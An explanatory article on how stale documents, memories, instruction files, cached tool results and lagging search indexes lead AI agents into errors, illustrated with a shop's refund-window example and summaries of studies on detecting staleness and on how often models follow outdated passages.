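# Stale information in AI agents: how outdated documents, memories and tool results cause errors, and what keeps them current

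## Where an agent's information comes from and how it goes out of date

Stale information was once correct but is no longer true, or no longer applies, when someone uses it. Printed timetables and price lists have always gone stale. The problem now affects artificial intelligence because companies use language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) to look things up and act on what they find.

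A language model working in this way is an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards a goal, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. For example, a shop's refund agent reads a customer's message, looks up the shop's rules, and either issues or refuses the refund.

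Training gives a model general knowledge up to some date, but not this morning's order status, and rarely a company's internal rules. The software around the model therefore collects material from elsewhere and adds it to the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next output. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) calls this step context assembly. Passages from a document index, stored memories, tool results, instruction files and policy documents all enter the context this way, and each can be true when someone records it but false by the time the agent uses it.

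### The five sources

A document index is a searchable copy of a collection such as a help centre or a company wiki. Retrieval means fetching relevant passages from the index. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model receives those passages along with the question.

Many indexes search by embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, so that texts on related matters get lists that lie close together. One of OpenAI's embedding models produces 1,536 numbers per text by default. The software computes an embedding $q$ for the question, compares it with the embedding $d$ of each stored passage, and returns the closest passages. The measure that OpenAI recommends in *Vector embeddings* is cosine similarity:

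$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert \, \lVert d\rVert}$$

OpenAI's embeddings all have length 1, so the similarity between two of them can be calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. This calculation does not take time into account. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions score almost the same against a customer's question, so the search cannot distinguish them without some extra signal about time.

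Stored memories are notes that an agent keeps from one session to the next. Instruction files serve a similar purpose, but people usually write them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses both. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code starts every session by loading a file called CLAUDE.md and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes that Claude has written for itself, such as build commands and debugging insights. That page also exists in conflicting versions. In one, Anthropic states that Claude Code does not read AGENTS.md, the equivalent file for other coding agents, and in another, that Claude can read it in place of CLAUDE.md. Neither statement is dated, and an index holding both could return either.

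A tool result is what the agent gets back when it calls another program, such as an order database or a flight search. It is usually current at the moment of the call, unless it comes from a cache, a local store of earlier responses that saves the time and cost of fetching them again.

Policy documents set out a company's rules, such as refund terms, spending limits and who may see which records. They reach the agent as a passage in the index, a line in an instruction file or a remembered rule. One policy can therefore exist in several copies, and somebody has to update all of them when the policy changes.

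### Stale, hallucinated and always wrong

Web engineers use "stale" in a different sense, based on age. The internet standard for caching, *HTTP Caching* by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, defines a stored response as fresh while its age is below a set lifetime, and stale after that. Suppose a shop's server gives a price a lifetime of 24 hours and the shop changes the price after one hour. For the next 23 hours, the cached price is wrong but still counts as fresh. A response past its lifetime may also still be correct. The standard provides for validation, in which the cache checks with the original server that its copy is still current. Validation can show that the copy matches the server, but not that the server has the right price. An agent needs statements that are true or applicable when it uses them, whatever their age.

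Staleness is also easy to confuse with hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test of hallucination in language models, defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input. In the paper's example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris has since hosted the 2024 games. The answer is wrong, but the paper does not count it as a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data.

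The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a broader definition of hallucination that includes outdated information about events. The narrower definition is more useful for fixing the problem, because hallucination and missing knowledge have different remedies. Bang and colleagues point out that declining to answer when uncertain reduces a model's hallucinations but adds nothing to its knowledge, while retrieval can supply missing knowledge. Neither remedy does much about a stale document, because a clear text gives the agent little reason for doubt and retrieval supplied the outdated text.

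An answer can therefore be faithful to its source and still false. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates faithfulness (consistency with the source provided) from factuality (truth about the world). An agent that finds "30 days" in the shop's policy and tells the customer "30 days" is faithful, but it is wrong if the shop has since moved to 14 days. If it found "30 days" and answered "14", it would be right, but it would be hallucinating under Bang and colleagues' definition. A check that only compares answers with their sources will therefore pass a stale answer. The model doesn't reliably correct the error either. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) found in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that an outdated document often overturns an answer the same model gets right without it.

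Some sources were wrong from the start rather than outdated. If someone typed "300 days" instead of "30" in a refund policy, every refund that relied on the extra 270 days was a mistake. If the policy was recorded correctly but later changed, only the refunds made after the change need attention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a memory store record both when a fact was true and when the store contained it, partly so that an operator can tell an outdated fact from one that was always false. Stale documents also differ from forged ones. Ahmed and colleagues stress that a stale document needs no malicious author, so checking who published it will not catch the problem.

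### One refund window, three faults

Suppose a shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14, and the new limit applies to every refund paid from 1 March, whatever the purchase date. A customer who bought a kettle on 10 February asks for a refund at the start of March, which is within the old window but outside the new one. The refund agent should decline, but it could pay the refund anyway, for any of three unrelated reasons.

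In one version of events, the manager announces the change at a staff meeting, but nobody edits the policy document. The index holds an exact copy of that document, so on 3 March the agent retrieves "30 days" and pays. All the software has worked as designed. The error comes from an outdated source, meaning an original record that is no longer true.

Suppose instead that a member of staff corrects the document on the morning of 1 March, but the shop rebuilds its index once a week and the next rebuild is due on 6 March. On 3 March the agent searches the index, gets the old passage and pays. Anyone who then opens the document will see 14 days and wonder where the agent got 30, because the agent used an outdated copy. This can also happen on a small scale in ordinary use of Claude Code. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does not re-read CLAUDE.md on each turn, so an edit made during a session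 generally takes effect in the next one unless the user runs a command that reloads the file.

In the remaining version, the shop keeps the refund window in a live settings table, which changes from 30 days to 14 at midnight. The customer writes late on 28 February. The agent queries the table, correctly gets 30 days, and asks for a photograph of the fault. The photograph arrives the next morning, and the agent pays the refund based on the previous night's lookup. That lookup is an expired reading, a tool result that was correct when the agent fetched it but out of date by the time the agent acted on it.

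Each fault has its own remedy, and applying the wrong one mostly leaves the error in place.

| Fault | Someone reviews and corrects the source | The shop refreshes the index | The agent looks again just before paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated source | Works, once the index has the correction too | Copies "30 days" again | Finds "30 days" again |
| Outdated copy | Finds nothing to correct | Works | Works only if the lookup bypasses the index |
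| Expired reading | Finds nothing to correct | Changes nothing, since the agent does not look again | Works |

The fixes in the table partly overlap in one case. Looking up the original document at the last minute also fixes the problem of an outdated copy, because the agent no longer uses the copy. It doesn't help if the original is out of date and nobody has corrected it. Correcting the original also makes any existing copy outdated until the next refresh.

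The delays can also add up. Suppose the rule changes on 1 March, someone corrects the document on the 4th, and the index copies the correction on the 6th. An agent that looks up the rule on the 5th and pays on the 7th is still using the old window six days after the change. An investigator can't identify the cause from a log entry showing only that the agent relied on "30 days". They also need to know when the rule changed, when the document changed, when the index last copied it, and when the agent read the figure and acted on it.

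### A document's date and its validity interval

Preferring the newest document works only sometimes, because a document's date records when someone wrote or published it but doesn't show its validity interval, the period during which its contents apply. A statute may still be in force decades after it was passed, while a price may be wrong within a week.

In Ahmed and colleagues' formal definition, a piece of evidence applies at time $t$ exactly when $t \in I$, where $I$ is the period in which the evidence is valid. The condition does not include the date of writing, and the same text can be right to follow one day and wrong the next. One of their examples is *Chevron*, a US Supreme Court decision that required judges to defer to federal agencies on certain questions. It stood for four decades until the court overruled it in 2024, in *Loper Bright*. Just before that ruling, a rule favouring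 recent documents would have marked down *Chevron* even though it was still good law. The same rule would have favoured an article published just after the ruling, even if the article was already stale because it explained *Chevron* as current law.

The refund window shows how much the wording of a change matters. If the shop had applied the 14-day limit only to purchases made from 1 March, the kettle bought on 10 February would still have the 30-day limit. The older text would be correct for that customer, and for some others until the end of March, while the newer text would apply to new customers. An agent that always used the latest version would refuse refunds that the shop owed.

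Some record-keeping systems store the period in which a value was true. *LEDGER* (2026), a design for agent memory, calls this valid time and separates it from recording time, when the value entered the memory. When a value changes, the old one stays in the store with an end date. The system stops using it to answer questions about the present but can still use it for questions about earlier dates. Librarians and archivists have a similar tool in *Date Valid*, a property in DCMI's widely used vocabulary for describing documents. DCMI defines it separately from the general date and notes that it is often a range.

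A statement's validity interval often ends when a later statement on the same matter supersedes it. Careful publishers mark this in both the old and the new document. A list of terms from DCMI (2002) has the word "superseded" at the top, with links to the two documents it replaced and to the 2003 document that replaced it. The caching standard by Fielding and colleagues opens with a notice that its predecessor is obsolete, but a notice in the new document doesn't help an agent that retrieves only the old one. An interval can also end without any newer document replacing the old one, as when a sale price expires on Sunday night.

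### Why acting raises the stakes

A person may notice that a chatbot's answer is stale before acting on it, but an agent can act on stale information without that check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that because agents act directly, their failures could cause harm with no opportunity for a human to intervene. A shop might recover a mistaken refund by emailing the customer an apology, but an email won't restore records that an agent deleted under an outdated retention rule.

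A stale line in an instruction file can cause the same error repeatedly. It goes into the context of every session that loads the file, and the agent may follow it each time until somebody edits the line.

Testing before launch offers limited protection, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that reliance on outdated information may appear only in real use. A refund agent that passed every test on 20 February, when the refund window was 30 days, could start paying wrong refunds on 1 March if the window changed that day, with no change to its model or code.

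## How a document index falls behind its sources, and how operators detect it

When a shop changes its refund policy from 30 days to 14, the index keeps the old text until software copies the document again. To do that, the software has to detect the change, fetch the new text, split it into passages, compute an embedding for each passage, write the passages to the index, delete the old ones, and clear any cached answers that relied on them. If a step fails, the agent may keep retrieving "30 days". Often nothing looks broken, because the search still returns relevant text at its usual speed.

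### Detecting and fetching a change

Some indexing services check for changes only when asked. Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, stores searchable documents in a "knowledge base". According to AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*, the operator must run a sync after every addition, edit or deletion. If nobody runs one, the index keeps the old text indefinitely. After a sync, the new text can take a few minutes to become searchable.

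Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, uses timestamps to find stored files that have changed since its last run. This catches ordinary edits, but Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* lists cases it misses. Renaming a folder may not update the timestamps of the files inside it, so the index keeps their old addresses. Restoring a deleted file doesn't update its timestamp either, so the file may stay missing from the index.

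LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, uses hashes instead, as LangChain's *index* describes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and almost any edit changes it. Hashes work even when timestamps are wrong, but the software has to read every document to compute them.

The basic measure for these steps is source-to-index lag, the time between a change in the source and the arrival of that change in the index:

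$$L = t_{\text{index}} - t_{\text{source}}$$

If staff correct the refund policy at 9 a.m. on 1 March and the new passage becomes searchable at 9 a.m. on 6 March, the lag is 120 hours. The indexing schedule limits how short the lag can be. Microsoft's *Index data from Azure SQL Database* gives five minutes as the shortest interval between indexing runs and advises operators who need faster updates to push changed rows to the index themselves.

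Average lag can mislead because it includes only the changes that reached the index. A missed change has no $t_{\text{index}}$, so a pipeline that misses one edit in ten can still show an average lag of a few minutes. To find missed edits, an operator can pick documents at random, fetch the originals, and compare them with the indexed text. If 194 out of 200 match, the index's estimated freshness is 97%.

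Fetching fails when the software loses access to a source. For example, Microsoft says that if a company's sign-in rules make the credentials of its connector for SharePoint Server, a system for storing company documents, expire before the next full crawl, the number of indexed items can drop to zero. Somebody will probably notice an empty index, but they might miss 40 unreadable files out of 10,000. Operators can find such files by watching the counts of items discovered, indexed and failed. Microsoft's *View your connection details and errors* describes these counts for its connectors. In Bedrock, a finished job gets the status "COMPLETE" and separate statistics show whether the documents were indexed, so an alarm that checks only the status could miss failures.

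### Splitting and embedding

Each passage needs a key that links it to its parent document. According to Microsoft's *Define an index projection for parent-child indexing*, Azure AI Search uses this link on its next run to update the passage containing a changed word and to delete surplus passages if the document gets shorter. Without a working link, the software can't tell which passages to replace, and the old and new versions may both remain in the index. An operator can check for this by counting passages with no parent key, and documents that have more passages in the index than their current text produces.

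Embedding can fail when an operator changes models. Each embedding model turns meaning into numbers in its own way, so comparing one model's numbers with another's gives a meaningless similarity score. Changing the model doesn't change the documents' hashes, so software that skips unchanged documents leaves the old embeddings in place. LangChain provides a "force update" setting for this situation. Without it, a search can rank a newly corrected passage against older ones using scores that aren't comparable.

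Storing the embedding model's name with each passage lets operators easily count how many passages came from each model. *The RAG Freshness Problem*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, also suggests re-embedding a fixed sample of documents and comparing the results with the stored embeddings. This check is reasonable because the same model should produce nearly the same embedding for the same text, but the post gives no source for its alarm thresholds.

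### Writing, deleting and clearing caches

LangChain's full cleanup deletes old passages only after it has written all the new ones, and LangChain warns that users may see duplicated content in the meantime. Deleting first would avoid the duplicates, but an agent looking for a refund policy, for example, would find nothing until the new version was written.

Searching for near-identical passages is an unreliable way to remove outdated versions because it can't distinguish a correction from a repetition. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of two notes, one placing a service on port 8000 and a later one placing it on port 8080. Their embeddings are almost the same, as are those of two notes that state the same fact in different words. The paper instead recommends checking whether two notes give different values for the same property of the same thing.

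Deleted documents can cause longer-lasting trouble. A deleted file has no timestamp, so a search for recently changed files won't find it, and its passages remain in the index as orphans. In an example from Flowise, a tool for building language-model applications, the operator changes one document from "Cat" to "Cats" and deletes another, "Dog". An incremental cleanup, which handles only the documents in the current update, replaces "Cat" but leaves "Dog" in the index.

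A full run can catch deletions because it fetches everything and removes from the index whatever it didn't find. But if it fetches only part of the collection, it also deletes passages whose sources still exist. *Indexing modes*, from the workplace search company Glean, warns operators never to run a full crawl on part of a collection, and LangChain gives a similar warning.

Products also differ in how they handle deletions by default. A Bedrock sync removes deleted documents. LangChain's indexing function deletes nothing unless the operator chooses a cleanup mode. Microsoft's connector for Dynamics 365, a business software suite, handles deletions only in full crawls. Its incremental crawls also skip permission changes, so the index can hold an outdated record of who may read a document. For Azure Storage, the operator has to set a deletion policy before the first run. If the operator adds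 it later, documents already deleted stay in the index even after a reset, and Microsoft suggests building a new index.

Microsoft's guidance conflicts on whether deleting a stored file also removes the passages it was split into from the index. Microsoft's page on index projections says the passages are removed if a deletion policy detects that the file is gone. But according to its Azure Storage page, neither of its two deletion methods works when one document becomes many index entries, and the operator must request the deletion directly.

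Users have reported faults that fit the second account. In *Azure AI Search native soft delete doesn't work when chunk skill added*, Cherny (2024) described an indexer that recognised a deleted file but left its passages in place, and suspected that suffixes on the passages' keys had prevented a match. In *Document not deleted when Blob is removed using Indexers*, Greentree found that deleted documents disappeared from an intermediate index but not from the final one. These individual reports don't show how common the problem is.

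An operator can count orphans by listing every parent key in the index and checking which documents still exist. Comparing the index's total with the source's is quicker. In *Records are not getting updated/deleted in Search Index*, sudeshna (2024), a Microsoft employee, described a case in which the record counts didn't match and deletions hadn't reached the index. But totals can match by accident, since ten orphans and ten missing documents cancel out.

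Even with a correct index, an agent can repeat an outdated answer from a cache. Some systems use semantic caching, which reuses earlier results for any new question that is close enough in meaning. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) points out that a correct match can still return stale information if the underlying page has changed. The paper's system estimates the risk that stored evidence is out of date before reusing it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that a document removed from an index can still influence cached prompts and summaries. If the operator records which passages each cached answer used, software can count and delete answers older than the latest change to those passages.

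Operators can monitor the whole pipeline by tracking the age of retrieved passages. The most useful measure of age is the time since the software last confirmed that a passage matched its source. If the index refreshes nightly and the median age rises from half a day to four days, some step has probably stalled. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a checklist for machine-learning systems at Google, recommends measuring a model's age at each stage of its training pipeline to find where a stall occurred.

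### Why ordinary quality scores miss the fault

Groundedness scores measure how closely an answer follows the retrieved text, so an answer that repeats a stale passage scores well. *PentaRAG* (2025), for example, uses a score from 0 to 1, where higher values mean closer agreement.

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how little such a score may depend on the retrieved text. The average score stayed between 0.893 and 0.902 across all the retrieval methods, and rose to 0.978 with no retrieved text. The scoring software looked for contradictions between the answer and the retrieved text, so it could not find any when no text was retrieved.

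Checking whether a source is current therefore requires a separate test. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, includes one for regulated settings such as banking. The test uses a versioned record of the document collection to check whether the retrieved documents were current on the date of the decision. The toolkit's checks can return "unknown" as well as a score.

Similarity search doesn't favour the newer version either. In *StaleBench* (2026), a test of agent memory, it returned the stale version of a fact 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. In *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025), search by similarity alone never returned the newest relevant item. Adding a bonus for recent documents helped, but on real data the improvement was partial and depended on the settings. tianpan.co's *Stale Retrieval*, another practitioner's post,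 makes a stronger claim, attributing "essentially perfect" accuracy to this kind of bonus.

Recording document versions explicitly may make retrieval more accurate. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that the 2025 system *VersionRAG* reached 90% accuracy on a set of questions about versioned documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

Measures of ranking quality can also overlook outdated documents. NDCG, a common one, gives a high score when relevant documents appear near the top of the results. *TEMPO* (2026) calls such measures "temporally blind". In its example, a search for how Bitcoin changed between 2017 and 2024 could score well by returning several 2015 documents about Bitcoin.

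Test sets go out of date too. If the shop wrote a test in January with the answer "30 days", in March the test would pass an agent that retrieved the old policy and fail one that retrieved the new policy.

A test set can remain usable after its document collection changes, however. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) used 203 programming questions about LangChain to compare October 2024 and October 2025 snapshots of ten related code and documentation collections. LangChain's main collection shrank by 67%, from 11,037 documents to 3,628. The *Stale Retrieval* post by tianpan.co uses this figure to show how quickly an index can go out of date. But the 2025 snapshot supported every key fact needed for 202 of the 203 questions, largely because related projects covered the same material.

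The ranking of search models also stayed fairly similar. The correlation between the 2024 and 2025 rankings, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.978 on one measure and 0.692 on another. These results depended on having a language model reassess which documents were relevant in 2025. Scoring against the original files would have given worse results. The key facts also came from the original answers, so Kuissi and colleagues showed that the newer documents still supported those answers, but not that the answers were still correct.

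### What machine-learning monitoring can detect

Companies often monitor the data entering their machine-learning systems, and they can use the same methods on an index. A schema check tests whether each record has the expected fields and plausible values. Breck and colleagues give the example that an adult's height should be between one and ten feet. For an index, the schema might require each passage to have text, a parent key and the date of its last refresh.

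Missing-data alarms compare what arrived with what should have arrived. An engineer quoted in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) described such a gap: "This data is supposed to have 50 states, there's only 40". For an index, a similar alarm could catch a lost folder or a program that has started turning PDFs into blank pages.

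Drift statistics compare the make-up of current data with that of earlier data. A common one is the population stability index (PSI). The operator sorts items into $n$ groups and calculates each group's share in the earlier data, $q_i$, and in the current data, $p_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

A PSI of zero means that the shares haven't changed, and a common rule of thumb treats values above 0.25 as a large shift. Suppose the shop's index has 10,000 passages, of which 50% are product guides, 30% cover delivery, and 20% cover refunds. A failed fetch followed by a cleanup removes 4,000 of the 5,000 product guides. The shares become 16.7%, 50% and 33.3%, and the PSI is

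$$(-0.333)\ln\frac{0.167}{0.5} + (0.2)\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} + (0.133)\ln\frac{0.333}{0.2} \approx 0.54$$

That would set off an alarm. But if the shop changes "30 days" to "14 days" in one passage, the passage is still about refunds, so no share changes and the PSI is exactly zero. Grouping passages by length wouldn't reveal the edit either, because both versions have the same number of characters. Even if the edit moved the passage from the refund group to the delivery group, the PSI would be only about 0.00000008.

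To detect an edit that the pipeline missed, the operator has to compare the index with the source. The missed edit leaves the index unchanged, so comparing the index with its own past can't reveal the fault, even with a more sensitive statistic.

### What studies of production systems found

Research on machine-learning failures supports monitoring the pipeline, although the older studies mostly concern systems that make predictions, such as which advertisement a user will click. Breck and colleagues drew up 28 tests and interviewed 36 Google teams about their use. No test was used by more than 80% of the teams. One of the least used tests checked whether live data matched the training data, even though mismatches had caused problems for many teams. Several teams assumed that a larger team supplying their data would notice any faults. Breck and colleagues warned that the larger team's checks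 might not cover everything the smaller team needed from the data.

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience and found that most outages in one of Google's largest machine-learning pipelines weren't specific to machine learning. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, gives their figures as 30% of outages inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems, which spread work across many machines. In *SRE for ML*, Underwood (2021) similarly noted that once a model is stable, quality problems often come from causes such as stalled pipelines and incorrect configuration.

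An index pipeline can stall in the same ways, so these findings are relevant to stale documents. But they come from one company, and a study of outages includes only the faults that people noticed. People may not notice when a search service returns last month's refund policy, because the service is still running. In another talk, *ML Outage Fable*, Underwood (2021) observed that the public is often the first to detect an incident because model quality is hard to monitor.

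Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers from different companies. Many used schema checks, limits on values, or alarms for missing data. Ten described updating their test sets after failures in live use. Checks also went out of date when staff left, because the remaining engineers couldn't always interpret the limits a former colleague had set.

A more recent review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), suggests that evidence on how well monitoring works is still thin. It covers 94 sources, 37 of them academic and 57 from elsewhere, such as company publications, and lists freshness among the properties that operators monitor. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.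 No source covered an entire production system, and the evidence on generative AI came mostly from non-academic sources and vendors' claims. An operator buying a freshness monitor in 2026 is therefore unlikely to find good evidence of how many stale answers it prevents.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites a survey in which 77% of respondents either had no monitoring tools or had built their own. According to the paper, practitioners who receive an alert have to match signals from different systems by hand and contact the teams that supply the data.

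### False alarms

People learn to ignore alarms that are usually wrong. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that about 90% of alerts didn't need immediate action, and that people typically ignored most of them. Another said the hard part was choosing the thresholds, because nobody knew where to set them. At one company, engineers had built another model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often people had acted on similar ones.

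False alarms are a bigger problem when stale documents are rare. Suppose the shop runs a statistical check on 2,000 documents every day and the check wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff receive 20 false alarms a day, or 140 a week. If only one document a week is out of date, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine, even if the check never misses a stale document.

Comparing the index directly with its sources should produce fewer false alarms than checking documents' ages, which also flags every old document that is still correct. If the source has "14 days" and the index has "30 days", the indexed copy is outdated. But when a source is temporarily unreachable, all its passages can look like orphans, so the software should confirm that the documents are gone before it deletes anything.

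### Questions whose answers have just changed

An operator can test the whole pipeline by asking about a fact that has just changed. On 1 March, the shop asks its agent how long customers have to return a kettle and expects the answer "14 days". A wrong answer could come from a missed edit, a leftover passage or an old cache entry. Asking again with the cache switched off helps distinguish a cache fault from an index fault.

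The expected answer has to come from outside the system being tested. *StaleBench* takes the current value of each fact from dated Wikidata records or from a schedule of changes, never from the search results. The shop should likewise get its expected answers from the manager who changed the rule. If nobody has edited the policy document, a test based on it will mark the outdated answer, "30 days", as correct.

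Operators need separate test questions for deleted documents. If the shop ends its gift-card scheme, staff can ask the agent how to buy a gift card. If the agent gives instructions, it has probably retrieved an orphan, an index entry whose source document has been deleted.

The number of questions determines how much the test can detect. If the pipeline misses a fraction $f$ of all changes, and the operator tests $n$ changes chosen at random, the chance of including at least one missed change is

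$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With $f = 5\%$, 20 questions give a 64% chance, and 60 questions give a 95% chance. But operators may choose important or well-known changes instead of random ones. Staff probably take more care over those documents, so the test could make the pipeline look better than it is.

An agent can also pass the test by luck if the index holds both versions of the refund policy, because one wording of the question may retrieve the new version while another retrieves the old one. Asking the question in several wordings is a better test than repeating it, since a search will often return the same passages for the same words.

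Some test failures will be false alarms. If the shop refreshes its index every night and changes a policy at 9 a.m., a wrong answer at noon may still harm a customer, but it reflects the normal lag rather than a broken pipeline. The shop also has to update the expected answers whenever a rule changes again, or the test will fail agents that answer correctly.

An agent can answer the questions in these tests correctly and still act on outdated data, for example by paying a refund based on an earlier lookup.

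## What models do with an outdated document

A model may avoid repeating an error from an outdated search result if it learned the correct answer in training or notices from a date that the passage is old. Experiments show that models often follow the passage anyway. How often they do so depends on the subject, the wording of the instructions and the other passages in the context.

### Correct answers that an outdated document overturns

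Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 questions whose official answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. One is about beta-blockers, which doctors used to prescribe routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped well. Each question has a current answer, a superseded answer and a short document supporting each.

Their main measure is the poisoning rate. The model first answers every question without a document, and the researchers set aside the questions it gets wrong. They then add the outdated document to the remaining questions and count how many answers are no longer correct:

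$$P = \frac{\text{correct answers lost after adding the outdated document}}{\text{answers correct without any document}}$$

This measures only the harm retrieval does on questions the model would have answered correctly without it, so it isn't the share of all outdated documents that lead to wrong answers. Unclear answers also count as lost.

On medical questions, a neutral line giving only a year and the old recommendation turned correct answers into wrong ones in two small open models, 30% of them for Llama-3.1-8B and 37% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. This instruction made 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none. Labelling the document "most current" had a less consistent effect. Without the instruction, the label raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61% but barely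 changed Llama's, and with the instruction it made no detectable difference to either.

Larger models were no safer. With the instruction in place, rates across four open models and four subjects ranged from 17% to 91%. Llama-3.1-70B had both the lowest rate, in software, and the highest, in medicine. Without a document, GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, answered 92% to 100% of questions correctly in each subject. A single outdated document then overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The last two samples are too small to give reliable rates.

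Models also followed current documents. When six open models were given the current medical documents and the same instruction, each answered 86 or 87 of the 87 questions correctly. With the documents, they corrected 97–100% of the answers they had got wrong without them. This test used the instruction, so it is fairer to compare these results with the higher poisoning rates, not the 30% and 37% under neutral wording.

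These numbers allow a rough estimate of when retrieval does more harm than good. Let $a_0$ be a model's accuracy without documents, $a_c$ its accuracy with current documents, and $a_s$ its accuracy with stale ones. If a share $s$ of the documents is stale, accuracy with retrieval is $(1-s)a_c + s\,a_s$. This drops below $a_0$ when $s$ exceeds

$$s^* = \frac{a_c - a_0}{a_c - a_s}$$

Qwen2.5-7B answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly alone, 86 with current documents, and about 12 with outdated ones, assuming that an outdated document never corrected an error. Retrieval therefore improves its accuracy up to a threshold of about 47% outdated documents. If GPT-5.5 gets 83 right alone and would get all 87 right with current documents, its threshold is only about 5%. A model that already knows most of the answers has little to gain from current documents, but outdated ones can still cause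 many errors. These thresholds apply only to questions whose answers have changed, and many documents in an ordinary collection cover matters that haven't.

The documents in the study were also unusually short, often a single sentence. A real guideline has headings, references and explanations that could reveal its age or make it more persuasive. An automatic judge graded the answers. It agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of a sample of 200 answers, but on only 84% of the sampled answers about platform policy.

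### The same document on two dates

The current and outdated documents in those tests recommend different things, so a model might prefer one for its content. To rule this out, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals with a known end date and showed the model the same old document in two prompts that differed only in the question's date. One date fell while the document still applied, and the other fell after the change. In both prompts, the model chose between the old answer and the new one.

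They measured how much more often a model chose the old answer while it was valid than after it had lapsed:

$$G = R_{\text{valid}} - R_{\text{superseded}}$$

A model that always switches at the right time scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the date scores zero. The researchers also ran versions of the prompt that included a sentence or small table showing when the old evidence stopped applying.

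| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The two large models switched correctly on 6 and 7 of the 50 questions with dates alone, and on 47 to 50 with an explicit end date. The small models improved much less.

When a model has only the dates, its errors come partly from missing information. A document from 2019 and a question from 2025 don't show whether anything changed in between, so the model needs that information from elsewhere. An explicit end date reduces the task to comparing two dates. The test also offered the new answer as an option. Without that option, a refund agent with a document saying the 30-day window ended on 1 March would still need another source for the new 14-day window.

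A model may recognise that a document is outdated and still follow it. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations "superseded", although it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. But when the prompt told it to follow the document, it failed on 35 of the 53 questions it had previously answered correctly.

The researchers also looked inside the two large models. They ran the same prompt twice with one date changed, then copied the model's internal numbers for that date from one run into the other. This shifted the model's preference between the answers almost as much as changing the date in the text did. Copying the numbers for the document's own date, which was the same in both runs, had almost no effect. The parts of the model involved also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and quantities, so they don't seem to be specific to detecting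 old information. The researchers tested each model on 20 questions, chosen because it already switched answers correctly on them.

### Current and outdated passages together

Search often returns both the current and outdated versions of a fact. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a large test of this situation, *HoH*, from monthly copies of Wikipedia. Their software compares two versions of an article, finds the sentences that changed, and discards edits that only alter the wording. A language model then writes a question about each changed fact, with the new and old answers, and the two versions of the sentence serve as current and outdated evidence. The collection has 96,124 questions, and the experiments used 10,000 of them.

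The table shows how models answered when the context held one current passage and two irrelevant ones on a similar subject, before and after the researchers added one outdated passage. All figures are percentages. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong or misleading ones, with admissions of uncertainty counted as zero.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Score, before → after |
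|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0 → 80.8 | 4.3 → 14.6 | 88.7 → 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4 → 68.5 | 4.9 → 19.4 | 84.5 → 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2 → 53.7 | 4.1 → 19.9 | 73.1 → 33.8 |

Raising the number of irrelevant passages from two to six lowered the largest model's score by less than one point, so extra text alone doesn't explain the loss.

The order of the passages also affected scores, but in opposite directions for different models. With the same four passages, Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.6 with the newest first and 54.4 with the oldest first, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.9 and 48.3 respectively. An operator who orders passages to suit one model could therefore get worse answers after switching to another.

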